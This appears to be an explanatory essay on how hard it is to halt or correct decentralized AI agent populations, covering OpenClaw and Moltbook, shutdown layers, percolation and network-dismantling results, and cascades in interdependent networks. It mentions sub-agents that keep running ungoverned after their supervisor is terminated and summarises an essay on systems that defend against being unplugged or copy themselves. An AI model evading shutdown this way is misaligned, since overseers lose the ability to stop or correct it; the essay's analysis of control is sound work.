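# Decentralized AI agent populations: resilience to failure and the ability to halt or correct them

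## What decentralized, resilient and controllable mean for a population of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a software loop with tools, so it can take many steps toward a task without a person directing each one. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. The software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. This division matters for stopping an agent because the model and harness often run on different machines belonging to different people. For example, a company may host the model in a data centre while the harness runs on a customer's laptop.

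A population of agents is a set of agents that share a model, infrastructure, messages or a task, and that someone might need to stop or correct as a group. The agents need not know about one another. Reid and colleagues use the narrower term "multi-agent system" for agents that can affect what the others do or know, for instance by sending messages or editing the same files. Ten thousand agents that call the same model but never interact fall outside that term. They are still a population because one change to the model affects all of them.

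Resilience is how well a population keeps working when parts of it fail or are removed. Controllability is the ability of authorized people to halt or correct the whole population within a stated time. (Control theorists have a stricter notion, structural controllability, which means being able to drive every member of a network to any chosen state.) The definition includes a time limit because taking a week to switch off a population is fast enough for some purposes but too slow for others. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, argue that besides the authority to act, an overseer needs the causal power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation and a procedure to follow. A supervisor who sees only an agent's final output, while another company holds the logs, lacks at least the necessary information.

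### Six layers

A population can be decentralized in one respect and centralized in another, so the word needs a layer attached to it. A layer is decentralized when it has no single part whose loss or refusal stops the whole. Six layers matter for AI agents:

- the model's weights, meaning the trained numbers that make up the model
- the computers on which the agents run
- the credentials, such as keys and accounts, by which other services recognize them
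- the messages that pass between them
- coordination, meaning whatever sets what they do and when
- legal ownership

The agents that run on OpenClaw and meet on Moltbook are a mixed case. OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began in November 2025, keeps an agent running on its user's own machine. Moltbook, which Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026, is a discussion site where agents post and humans can only watch.

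The computers and their ownership are decentralized, but it is hard to say how much because the widely reported numbers are unreliable. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours, but according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), researchers at the security company Wiz traced them to about 17,000 human owners, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. *Governance by Design* (2026) gives a lower count of about 770,000 registered agents after a week, of which some 90,000 were active over a three-week study period. Someone planning a shutdown owner by owner needs to know the number of owners, and 17,000 is still a lot of people to contact.

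Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who governs the agents. When one organisation governs every agent, it can act on all of them unilaterally. When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, no single organisation can do this. In what they call open environments, nobody has the authority to shut down everyone's agents. In terms of ownership, Moltbook's population is close to an open environment.

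The messages, by contrast, all pass through Moltbook, which Meta bought in March 2026, so one company could close the channel. Credentials are nearly as concentrated, because agents log in to the site with access tokens and owners prove that an agent is theirs through an account on X.

Coordination of the agents on Moltbook is split between the site and the agents' owners. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that when an owner installs Moltbook on an OpenClaw agent, the agent adds a step to its recurring checklist to fetch an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. (*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* puts the interval at about four hours.) Whoever edits that one file can therefore change what a very large number of independently owned agents do on the site. But the files in which an owner sets the agent's character and standing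 instructions stay on the owner's private installation, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that Moltbook cannot reach them there.

The remaining part is the weights. OpenClaw can call models from several companies or run one locally, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) adds that the software can choose among them by performance, cost or availability. Thousands of owners had nonetheless settled on Claude, Anthropic's model, through flat-rate subscriptions. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped those subscriptions from powering OpenClaw, and some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). This was only a billing change, and Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that owners could keep using Claude if they paid by usage. But Anthropic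 could have refused all OpenClaw requests at its own servers, without locating any laptops or identifying their owners. Every harness that relied on Claude alone would then have had no model to run.

This population has thousands of separate owners and machines, but at one layer it depends on one company's consent. That dependence was partly habit. A week before the change took effect, Hugging Face, which hosts openly downloadable models, had published *Liberate your OpenClaw 🦀* (2026), which explains how to move agents to an open model, either on a hosted service or on the owner's own hardware. One of the suggested models runs well on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. An owner who runs the model locally has weights that no company can withdraw. I think a stop that relies on everybody using the same supplier may work well the first time and much less well the second.

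The opposite mistake is to count suppliers and assume they are independent. On 3 September 2026, users reported trouble with Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini (Lyon, 2026, *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*). CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* noted that the providers had identified no common cause, so the overlap could have been a coincidence or the result of a shared dependency that nobody outside could see. A shared dependency is a service that many agents need, such as a model server, a cloud region or an identity system. An agent that switches between three companies' models looks decentralized at the weights layer, but it is less so if all three companies rely on the same piece of infrastructure.

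### Halting, correcting and breaking up

Halting a population means stopping every member from acting and keeping them all stopped. Correcting it means changing what the members do while they keep running. Breaking it up means cutting the connections between members so that they can no longer work together, although each may keep running on its own.

Moltbook illustrates the differences. If Meta took the site offline, the agents would lose their main meeting place, but none would halt; they would keep running on their owners' machines and doing other tasks for them. If Meta instead edited the instruction file, it would correct the agents' behaviour on the site, probably within the hour at the default setting, without changing their private instructions. If a model company refused to serve the agents, that would halt those with no other model and barely affect the rest.

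Halting is also harder when agents can start other agents. Reid and colleagues describe how sub-agents can keep running, unseen and ungoverned, after an operator terminates the agent supervising them. They list three remedies: the supervisor can pass the shutdown signal to its sub-agents, each agent can have a time limit after which it shuts down, and the platform can cap how many sub-agents run at once. The first remedy needs a stop order, a message that an agent must receive and obey in order to halt, whereas the time limit works even when no message arrives.

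Withdrawn permissions raise the same difficulty. Jenkins and colleagues note that when a user revokes consent partway through a job, the revocation may not reach every agent working on it, and agents further down the chain may continue as if they still had permission. Reid and colleagues propose that agents check their authority before every privileged action instead of only once at the start. This reduces the risk if agents can reach an up-to-date record of permissions, but they note that identity systems without a central provider have no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid.

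### A network of ten agents

Network science has terms for describing how a population breaks up. In a drawing of ten agents, A to J, each agent is a dot, called a node. A line between two nodes is an edge and means that those two agents exchange messages. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. In this example, A has edges to B, C, D, E and F, and B and C also share an edge. F has an edge to G, and G has one to H. I and J share an edge but have none to any other agent.

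That makes nine edges. A has degree five and no other node has more than two, so A is a hub, a member with far more links than most. Eight of the ten agents, A to H, can reach one another by following lines. Network scientists call a connected part that holds a sizable share of all the nodes a giant component. (They normally mean networks of thousands of nodes or more, and ten is only enough to show the idea.)

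Removing H leaves the other agents connected. Removing A instead splits the rest into four pieces, the largest of which is F, G and H. The population has then lost its giant component, even though the remaining agents are still running. Percolation theory deals with what fraction of nodes must be removed to cause this collapse in a large network, and the tipping point is called the percolation threshold.

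Suppose an engineer worries that A will crash and adds three lines: B to F, C to D, and E to G. If A is then lost, seven of the remaining nine agents stay connected, whether A crashed or a court ordered somebody to switch it off.

The extra lines in the second drawing make the population harder to break up, but they also make it easier to halt by message, as long as the agents relay the order and obey it. Suppose the authorities have removed A and send a stop order through B, with each agent passing it on. The order reaches only B and C in the first drawing, but all seven connected agents in the second.

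The drawing also shows only the message layer. If all ten agents call one model server, a drawing of those calls would have ten lines running to a single hub. Switching off that server would halt all ten agents, including I and J, which no message could reach.

### Redundancy against accidents and against a deliberate stop

Spare parts and routes are there to keep a system running through accidents. The question is whether they also keep it running when someone deliberately tries to stop it, and if so, at which layers and against which kinds of stop.

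One argument that they do comes from a forum essay, *Can't we just unplug it?*, which grew out of a conversation with officials at Britain's foreign ministry. Its author coined "un-unpluggability" for the quality of being hard to shut down and listed six properties that produce it:

- rapidity: the system gains power too fast for anyone to react
- imperceptibility: nobody notices the gain in power, or the harmful ends, in time
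- robustness: the system has no single point of failure
- dependence: people rely on the system, so unplugging it hurts them
- defence: the system can act against those who try to unplug it
- expansionism: the system copies itself, spreads or grows

According to the essay, enough of any one of these properties can make a system very hard to unplug. Expansionism gets special mention because copying tends to bring the others, since copies provide both redundancy and repair.

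Robustness is the property closest to decentralization. Software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious flaw, and they plan explicitly for someone unplugging a machine. A system with many points of failure is harder to stop deliberately, because someone has to find and keep track of each one and then act against it. The essay says that it offers no remedy, and it separates this problem from the question of whether an AI system would try to prevent its own shutdown. The argument therefore applies to ordinary deployments. Developers have strong commercial reasons to build robust systems, so a population could become hard to stop even if no agent ever resisted.

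The weak point is the assumption that a stop has to proceed machine by machine. The essay's examples include the internet, ant colonies and decentralized insurgencies, and none of those has a model server. Where agents share a dependency that an authorized person can switch off, the number of machines hardly matters. (A single switch is of course also a single thing to break or misuse.)

In their failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, dated 8 October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki trace how harm might spread and which barriers would have to fail. They accept that an off switch is often a practical and effective safeguard, but point out that it depends on people being able to identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Stopping one component does not necessarily stop the process it contributes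 to. If several instances run at once and feed other automated systems, switching off one ends the wider activity only if the rest depend on it or somebody can interrupt them too. Even a complete stop does not undo what people and other systems have already done with the output.

They nevertheless hold that distribution does not by itself make a network uncontrollable. Isolation boundaries, coordinated authorization, monitoring and shutdown procedures can preserve the ability to intervene. They summarize that ability as

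$$C_{\text{int}} = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)$$

where $L$ is the ability to locate the process, $O$ is how observable its behaviour is, $A$ is the availability of effective authority, $I$ is the ability to isolate or interrupt components, $D$ is how far important functions depend on the system, and $B$ is the availability of independent fallback capacity. The formula is a checklist in mathematical dress. Sienicki and Sienicki give no functional form and no measurements, and they say plainly that the effects vary with the deployment.

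The last term is still useful because it separates spare capacity in the service from spare copies of the agents. A hospital with a second way to schedule operations can more easily order a halt to its scheduling agents, but spare copies of those agents make the halt harder to carry out. The fallback also has to be independent of the fault, so a second set of agents running the same faulty model doesn't count.

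The essay describes what happens when redundancy grows and nothing else changes, while Sienicki and Sienicki describe what people could build alongside it, so the two works conflict less than they first appear to. The main question is whether anyone will build those additions for populations with many owners, and Reid and colleagues give reason to doubt it. When a failure spreads through shared infrastructure such as model registries, identity providers and large marketplaces, no single operator can halt it. Parts of a solution exist in other fields, including the circuit breakers that suspend trading on stock exchanges and the teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks. No standards body has brought the operators together to assemble these parts, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt across everyone's systems.

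## Breaking up a network by removing its members

In the ten-agent network above, losing A did far more damage than losing H. Which nodes are lost also matters in much larger networks, where the percolation threshold depends heavily on how the nodes to remove are chosen.

### Random failures and deliberate attacks

Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), built two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so the mean degree (the number of links per node) was 4 in both. The first was a random graph, where every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link and most nodes end up with roughly four. They built the second by adding nodes one at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This rule, preferential attachment, produces a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $k$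 is proportional to $k$ raised to a fixed negative exponent. Most nodes in such a network, called scale-free, have very few links, and a small number have a great many.

They then removed nodes, either at random to imitate failures or starting with the most connected to imitate an attack. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of nodes at random left the average distance between nodes unchanged, while removing the most connected 5% doubled it. Random removal shrank the largest connected piece slowly, with no clear breaking point. The attack broke up the network once it had removed 18% of the nodes.

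Real networks looked even more fragile. One map of the Internet had 6,209 nodes, each a network run by one organisation, such as an internet provider. It broke up when about the best-connected 3% were removed, which is fewer than 200 nodes. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up at 6.7%. The review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* adds that food webs should survive the random loss of about 95% of their species but break up when the best-connected 20% disappear.

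Albert and colleagues reported that a random graph breaks up once 28% of its members are removed, with no substantial difference between random and targeted removal. The exact threshold for random removal in this network is actually 75%, as the next few paragraphs show, though a figure near 28% is plausible for targeted removal. A random graph is therefore also much easier to break up deliberately than by accident, although the gap is wider in scale-free networks.

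### Where the threshold comes from

Pick a link at random and follow it to the node at its end. A node with ten links sits at the end of ten times as many links as a node with one, so this procedure favours well-connected nodes. The average degree of the node it reaches is

$$\kappa = \frac{\langle k^2 \rangle}{\langle k \rangle}$$

where $\langle k \rangle$ is the mean degree and $\langle k^2 \rangle$ is the mean of the squared degrees. One of that node's links is the one just followed, which leaves $\kappa - 1$ leading onward. If $\kappa - 1$ is greater than 1, each step opens more routes than it uses up, and the connected piece keeps growing until it takes in a sizable share of the network. If $\kappa - 1$ is less than 1, the routes die out. A giant component therefore exists while $\kappa$ exceeds 2. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000),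 derived this condition and then learned that the mathematicians Molloy and Reed had found it earlier by a different method.

Now remove a fraction $p$ of the nodes at random. Of the $\kappa - 1$ onward links, only $(1-p)(\kappa - 1)$ still lead to a surviving node, on average. The giant component disappears when that number falls to 1, so the critical fraction is

$$p_c = 1 - \frac{1}{\kappa - 1}$$

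with $\kappa$ measured before the removal. Cohen and colleagues got there by a slightly longer route. They calculated the degrees that the surviving nodes have left, which gives a new ratio of $\kappa(1-p) + p$, and setting this equal to 2 yields the same $p_c$. Callaway, Newman and colleagues, in *Network robustness and fragility* (2000), obtained an equivalent result with generating functions, which pack a whole distribution of degrees into one power series. Their version also lets a node's chance of survival depend on its degree, which turns out to be useful for attacks.

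The derivation assumes that the network is random apart from its degrees and has few short loops. A population of agents is unlikely to satisfy this exactly, since agents that have the same owner or work on the same job probably talk mostly to each other. The formula therefore gives a first estimate, which could be improved with a map of the agents' actual messages.

In a random graph with a mean degree of 4, the degrees follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the mean squared degree is $4^2 + 4 = 20$. That gives $\kappa = 20/4 = 5$ and a threshold of $1 - 1/4$, or 75%.

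If every node has exactly four links, the mean squared degree is only 16. Then $\kappa = 4$ and the threshold is $1 - 1/3$, or about 67%. This network has as many links as the random graph, but random failures break it up more easily because it has no unusually well-connected nodes to hold the remaining nodes together.

The third example is a power law with exponent 2.5 and degrees from 4 to 100. Summing over the whole-number degrees gives a mean of about 8.7 and a mean square of about 163, so $\kappa$ is 18.8 and the threshold is $1 - 1/17.8$, or about 94%. Some of that robustness comes from having more links. A random graph with the same mean degree would break at about 88%. The hubs account for the rest, because although random removal destroys them at the same rate as other nodes, the few that survive each keep many nodes connected.

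Larger networks with this exponent have larger maximum hubs, which increases $\kappa$. Cohen and colleagues modeled the Internet as a power-law network with more than a million nodes and estimated that it would break up only after losing over 99% of its nodes at random. An infinite power-law network with an exponent of 3 or less would not break up unless it lost all its nodes.

### Removing the hubs first

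An attacker who removes a network's most connected nodes lowers the highest remaining degree and also cuts the other nodes' links to the removed ones. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) calculates how many links are lost this way. If the degree distribution follows a power law with exponent 2.5, the chance that a given link leads to a removed node is the cube root of the fraction of nodes removed. Removing the top 1% of nodes therefore cuts about 22% of each remaining node's links on average.

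The threshold follows from the same argument as before, except that onward links count only if the node at the end of the link is still there. If $P(k)$ is the share of nodes with degree $k$, and the attacker removes everything above degree $k_{\max}$, the giant component vanishes when

$$\sum_{k \le k_{\max}} k(k-1)P(k) = \langle k \rangle$$

Applying this to the three examples gives the last column below.

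| Network | Mean degree | κ | Share to remove at random | Share to remove, most connected first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 4 | 5 | 75% | 36% |
| Every node has four links | 4 | 4 | 67% | 67% |
| Power law, degrees 4 to 100 | 8.7 | 18.8 | 94% | 46% |

(The second network has no hubs to start with, so a list drawn up in advance is no better than chance. An attacker who recounted the links after each removal would do better.)

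The 46% is surprisingly high for a supposedly fragile network. It is high because every node has at least four links. Solving the equations of Cohen and colleagues for exponent 2.5 gives a threshold of about 45% when the minimum degree is 4, but only about 6% when it is 1. Their equations treat degrees as continuous, which is a rough approximation for low degrees, and the exact sum for a minimum of 1 gives a threshold closer to 2%. Callaway and colleagues found that removing the most connected 1% of nodes is enough at exponent 2.7. The fragility of scale-free networks therefore depends on their having many nodes with only one link.

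Whether redundancy against accidents also protects a population from deliberate removal depends partly on how the agents are connected. Hubs, the agents with the most connections, help the population withstand accidents but leave it vulnerable to anyone who knows which agents they are. Giving every agent a few spare contacts protects the population against both accidents and deliberate removal, and a developer might well do that for ordinary reliability.

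Callaway and colleagues noticed that some researchers called these networks fragile and others called them robust based on the same kind of data. At an exponent of 2.7, breaking up the network requires removing only 1% of the nodes, but that 1% includes every node with more than about ten links. Someone trying to break up such a network therefore has to identify moderately connected members, who are much more numerous than the major hubs.

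Communication slows before the network breaks up. Cohen and colleagues argue that near the threshold, the typical distance between two nodes grows with the square root of the size of the connected piece, whereas in a healthy network it grows with the logarithm. For a piece with 10,000 nodes, the distance would rise from a handful of steps to on the order of a hundred. A partial attack could therefore slow a population that coordinates by relaying messages, and it would slow a relayed stop order just as much.

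### Better targets than the biggest hubs

Removing hubs one by one, starting with the most connected, is a good strategy but not the best, because hubs often link to one another and removing a second hub beside the first may add little. Network dismantling is the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network into small pieces. Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues proved in *Network dismantling* (2016) that this problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method guaranteed to find the smallest set in every network, and practical methods only approximate it.

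Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, proposed scoring each node by its surroundings as well as its own degree. Their score, Collective Influence, is

$$\mathrm{CI}_\ell(i) = (k_i - 1)\sum_{j}(k_j - 1)$$

where $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$ and the sum runs over the nodes exactly $\ell$ steps away. The method removes the node with the highest score, recalculates and repeats. Consider an agent with 40 links, 39 of them to agents with no other contacts and one to an agent with three links. At $\ell = 1$ it scores $39 \times 2 = 78$. An agent with only three links, each to a hub with 21, scores $2 \times 60 = 120$ and goes first, because it may be what joins three busy regions together.

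Morone and Makse tested their method on a network of Twitter users. When it had removed enough users to destroy the giant component, removing the same number by simpler rankings still left a giant component with 30 to 70% of the network. They concluded that weakly connected nodes can matter more than hubs.

Braunstein and colleagues improved on the method and disputed the conclusion. A network without loops can be cut into pieces of at most 1,000 nodes by removing no more than about one node in a thousand. Their algorithm therefore looks for the smallest set of nodes whose removal destroys every loop, cuts up what remains, and then puts back any nodes that did not need to be removed. On a random graph with a mean degree of 3.5, it removed 17.8% of the nodes, compared with 20.6% for Collective Influence and 71% for random removal by the formula above. Their theory predicts a minimum of about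 17.5%. On the same Twitter network of 532,000 nodes, their algorithm removed 3.4% (roughly 18,000 accounts), compared with 5.6% (roughly 30,000) for Collective Influence.

To test the claim about weak nodes, they ran the algorithm on a random graph with a mean degree of 6 and did not let it remove any node with fewer than five links. The set of nodes to remove grew by only about 50 in a graph of 78,125, so no weakly connected node was indispensable. This seems a fair test for random graphs. The result is useful to anyone choosing which members to remove, since poorly connected members are probably the hardest to find.

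They also found that the value of removing one node depends on which others are removed with it. A thousand runs on one graph produced a thousand sets of almost the same size, and any two had about 82% of their nodes in common. But when they chose the nodes that appeared most often across all the runs, they had to remove 20.1% of the network instead of 17.8%. If several countries divide up a list of nodes to remove and one declines to act, the rest of the list may no longer be a good one and should be recalculated.

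The most thorough comparison, *NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), ran 30 methods on 185 real networks, ranging from 14 nodes to 1.69 million. It measured what share of the nodes each method had to remove before the largest connected piece held at most 10% of the original nodes. The median was 77% for random removal, 20% for removing nodes in order of their initial number of connections (degree), 16% when the method recounted degrees after each removal, and 14% for Collective Influence. The best methods that could handle nearly every network needed about 11%, and two of them typically finished in under two seconds. Machine-learning methods did not consistently beat these. Most of the gain therefore comes from targeting hubs, and cleverer targeting reduces removals by perhaps another third to a half. Because choosing targets takes little computing, an authority would mostly lack knowledge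 of how the network is connected.

An authority that removes members in an efficient order might see little effect until it has almost finished, which is a problem if it has to stop partway. Yang and colleagues report that the methods that needed the fewest removals in total ranked poorly on how much connectivity they left along the way. Cirigliano, Castellano and colleagues (2026) give a physical account of a similar effect in *Criticality and universality in network dismantling*. They removed links instead of nodes, in a nearly optimal order, and found that the giant component disappears abruptly, at the same moment as the last large set of loops. This held for random graphs with very different degree distributions, and simulations on real networks were consistent with it.

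### Whether the real Internet has such hubs

Network engineers objected to the claim that the Internet has an "Achilles' heel" because a few hubs hold it together. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet*, drew four small networks whose nodes had the same degrees but were wired differently. In one, the high-degree nodes sit in the middle, and removing them breaks the network apart. In another, they sit at the edge and each serves its own local users, so removing one cuts off only those users.

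Doyle and colleagues argue that the Internet's most connected nodes are near its edge, at least at the level of routers, the machines that forward data. A router can process only so much traffic, so it can have a few fast connections or many slow ones. Long-distance lines are expensive, which gives providers a reason to merge traffic locally before sending it across the country. The core therefore consists of fast routers with few links, and only routers near the users have many. Abilene, a backbone for American universities that published its full design, linked routers in 11 cities in a sparse mesh, and none had far more links than the rest. Doyle and colleagues calculated how much traffic different toy networks could carry, and found that one modelled on Abilene could carry more than a hundred times as much as one with central hubs.

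*Lessons from “A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet's router-level topology”* (Alderson, Doyle and Willinger, 2019) traces the mistake to a reversed implication. Preferential attachment produces both a power law and vulnerable central hubs, but a power law can arise in many other ways, so finding one does not show that the hubs are vulnerable. According to the paper, network engineers consider the matter closed, while many network scientists still repeat the original claim. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* (Li, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) adds that the literature had never defined "scale-free" precisely, which made it hard to distinguish assumed properties from results.

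The engineers are convincing about routers, but the nodes in the 2000 experiment were whole organisations' networks. Zhou and Mondragón, in *Redundancy and Robustness of the AS-level Internet topology and its models* (2004), also found that maps of that kind are extremely fragile when the best-connected nodes are removed. So the two sides were partly describing different layers of the internet. In practice, though, removing a large provider from the organisational map would mean stopping all its equipment, in many cities, at once. A court order or a bankruptcy might conceivably do that, but cutting a cable or breaking into one router would not.

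Both points carry over to agents. An agent that supervises 200 sub-agents has a high degree, but if those sub-agents communicate with no other agents, removing it cuts off only those 200 and leaves the rest of the population connected. It would rank first for removal by number of links, but might not if the ranking used a map of the links. If the hub on the map is a company's message service rather than a single agent, removing it means getting the company to act, which could be easier or harder than switching off a machine.

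### What breaking up a population of agents would achieve

Suppose an authority wants to stop a population of agents that coordinate by message. If the population has hubs and the authority knows which members they are, the results above suggest that it could break up the network by removing between a few per cent and a fifth of the members.

Targeting hubs works much less well when the attacker's knowledge of the network is incomplete. In the simulations in *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks*, overlooking only the biggest hub made an attack drastically less effective. The biggest hub in the paper's model of the Internet had 1,458 links. Large hubs are hard to overlook if someone can see the traffic, and the formula for $\kappa$ suggests a way to find them without a full map. In the power-law example above, an agent picked at random has 8.7 contacts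 on average, but an agent found by following a link has 18.8, so investigators who trace contacts from the agents they already hold will tend to reach hubs. Switching off agents in whatever order they turn up is closer to random removal, which in that example could eliminate nine agents in ten and still leave a giant component among the rest.

The calculations also assume that the network doesn't change during the removals, so the percentages apply only when members are removed much faster than the network regrows. The Twitter result involved about 18,000 removals, which would take six months at a hundred a day. In that time, a population of agents could form new links or replace its hubs, as OpenAI's agents did when they rebuilt their message board in July 2026.

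The weakest step in the analogy is from breaking up a network to stopping its members. In percolation theory, a node outside the giant component has not failed. Callaway and colleagues describe the threshold as the point where a network can no longer distribute things on a large scale. For electricity or data packets, that is close to a shutdown, because a power station that cannot reach customers is useless. But an agent that loses its contacts may still have a model, credentials and an unfinished task. Dismantling the Twitter network required removing 3.4% of its accounts. If the accounts were agents, the remaining 96.6%, about 514,000, would still be running, in groups of up to a thousand.

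How much breaking up the network matters depends on the task. If the agents need to pool their results or agree on a plan across the whole population, a breakup may prevent them from succeeding even though every surviving agent keeps working. It may also limit anything that spreads from agent to agent, such as a malicious instruction, and epidemic researchers use essentially the same threshold. But if each agent can do harm on its own, for instance by sending fraudulent emails, cutting the links between them achieves very little.

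Breaking up the network can even make a halt harder, because a stop order or correction that the agents relay to one another would have to start separately in each of more than 500 fragments. Where the agents can be expected to pass on such an order and obey it, it makes sense to send it before breaking up the network. The hubs spread the order fastest, so they are worth keeping until it has gone out.

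Agents that share a model server depend on it to run, so its failure stops them all and no percolation threshold is involved. Real populations have both dependency and communication links, so losing a node in one network can bring down nodes in another, which changes the mathematics considerably.

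## Failures that cascade between networks that depend on each other

The percolation thresholds above apply to a network that depends on nothing outside itself. But an agent needs a model server, the server needs electricity and a cloud provider's software, and the provider's engineers need working logins to repair any of it. When two networks depend on each other, a failure in one can stop nodes in the other, and their loss can then stop more nodes in the first. In the standard model, two networks that could each survive losing 70% of their nodes alone collapse together when one of them loses 40%.

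### How the cascade works

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), which *Nature* published in 2010, sets out the model. Its example is a power grid and its communication network. The power stations supply electricity to the network's computers and depend on those computers for control.

The motivating case is the blackout of 28 September 2003, which covered all of Italy except Sardinia. In a review, Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010) show a simulated cascade on a map of Italy's power and communication networks, where each communication server depends on the nearest power station. One station fails and cuts the power to four servers. Three more servers then lose their connection to the rest of the communication network. The power stations that depend on these seven servers shut down, and the cascade eventually covers more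 than half of the system.

The general model pairs each node in network A with a random node in network B, which has the same number of nodes. A node works only while its partner works and while it belongs to the giant component of its own network.

Take two random graphs with a mean degree of 4 and remove 40% of the nodes in A, which also stops their partners in B. In step 1, every node that has lost its connection to A's giant component shuts down, along with its partner. This takes more links out of B, so in step 2 the nodes that B's giant component has lost shut down, along with their partners in A. The steps continue to alternate in this way. Because the links in the two networks are unrelated, a node with many links in A may have a partner in B that hangs by a single link. The equations of Buldyrev and colleagues give the share of nodes still working after each step:

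| Step | 35% removed at the start | 40% removed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 48% | 39% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% |
| 10 | 46% | 27% |
| 14 | 46% | 11% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

With 35% removed, the cascade dies out and leaves 46% of the nodes working. With 40% removed, for a while it also seems to be dying out. Between steps 5 and 10, the share of working nodes falls by only about one and a half percentage points per step, and an operator might reasonably conclude that the worst was over. This plateau gets longer nearer the threshold, where the average number of steps grows with the fourth root of the number of nodes.

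### Why the collapse is abrupt

Let $r$ be the fraction of nodes left after the initial removal. Let $S$ be the chance that a node has at least one link, within its own network, to the component that survives the cascade. A node needs such a link in both networks, so the surviving component holds a share $rS^2$ of all nodes. In a random graph with mean degree $\langle k \rangle$, a node has on average $\langle k \rangle rS^2$ links to that component, and subtracting the chance of having none gives

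$$S = 1 - e^{-\langle k \rangle r S^2}$$

In an isolated network a node needs only one such link, so the exponent contains $S$ instead of $S^2$.

That square is what makes the collapse abrupt. When $S$ is small, the right-hand side for an isolated network is roughly $\langle k \rangle rS$. Very small values of $S$ can therefore solve the equation, and the giant component can shrink smoothly to nothing. For coupled networks the right-hand side is roughly $\langle k \rangle rS^2$, which is far less than $S$ when $S$ is small, so a small component can't sustain itself. The first solution other than zero appears at $S \approx 0.715$, when

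$$r = \frac{2.4554}{\langle k \rangle}$$

At a mean degree of 4, this threshold is 61%. Removing about 39% of one network's nodes therefore destroys both networks, whereas a random graph on its own would have to lose 75%. Just above the threshold, 31% of the nodes still work, but a slightly larger initial loss leaves none working. An isolated network that lost the same 39% would still have 54% of its original nodes connected to each other.

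### Hubs and partial dependence

Hubs protect a single network against random failures, but they do not protect coupled networks. Buldyrev and colleagues give two reasons. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, so it can fail even though its own links are intact. Also, for a given mean degree, a network with hubs must have more nodes with few links to balance them, and those nodes drop out first in each round of the cascade.

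The network in which every node has exactly four links shows the reversal. On its own it breaks up sooner than the random graph, but coupled to another network of the same kind it lasts until about 41%, slightly longer than the coupled random graphs. The change is even larger for power-law networks with an exponent of 3 or less: two that depend on each other have an ordinary threshold, even if they are infinite. (Matching hubs with hubs removes much of the weakness.)

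Full mutual dependence is an extreme assumption, since some servers have emergency power. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) lets only a fraction of each network depend on the other. It finds that below a certain level of coupling, failures still pass back and forth, but the giant component shrinks gradually, in proportion to the initial loss, instead of collapsing abruptly. If every node in B depends on A, the threshold is reached when about 21% of the nodes in A depend on B.

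If A does not depend on B and both are random graphs with a mean degree of 4, the equations give a threshold for B of 60% of A's nodes. This one-way threshold is between those for an isolated network (75%) and a mutually dependent pair (39%).

Weak coupling can lose its benefit when nodes link only to their neighbours. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, a 2012 paper, studied square grids of this kind and found that any coupling made the collapse abrupt. A single grid broke up after losing 41% of its nodes, and a fully coupled pair broke up after losing 17%. Power lines and cables resemble a grid much more than a random graph, so a few backup generators may help real infrastructure less than the random-graph result suggests.

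### What happened in Italy

The official record does not support describing the 2003 Italian blackout as a cascade that went back and forth between two networks. According to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association of European grid operators, the failures began at 03:01, when electricity jumped from a heavily loaded Swiss power line to a tree and the line shut off. A second Swiss line took on much of its load, which it could carry for about 15 minutes. Ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss coordination centre phoned Rome and asked it to cut imports by 300 megawatts, which was too little. Italy was using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water into storage, and the investigators concluded that switching off the pumps would have been enough.

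The second line failed at 03:25. The remaining lines into Italy disconnected about 12 seconds later, and the Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes after that. UCTE attributes the collapse to overloads, unstable voltage and protective shutdowns at power stations. It does not mention a failed communication network at this stage.

Communications failed later, during the restoration. The control centre in Rome lost all data from the Florence area and northern Rome from 06:31 to 13:17, and from Naples and Palermo for part of that time. Johnson's account of the blackout's wider effects describes mobile phone masts losing power and parts of the internet going down as batteries ran out. So the power failure damaged communications, which made it harder to restore power. But there is no evidence that the loss of communications shut down more power stations, as it does in the model.

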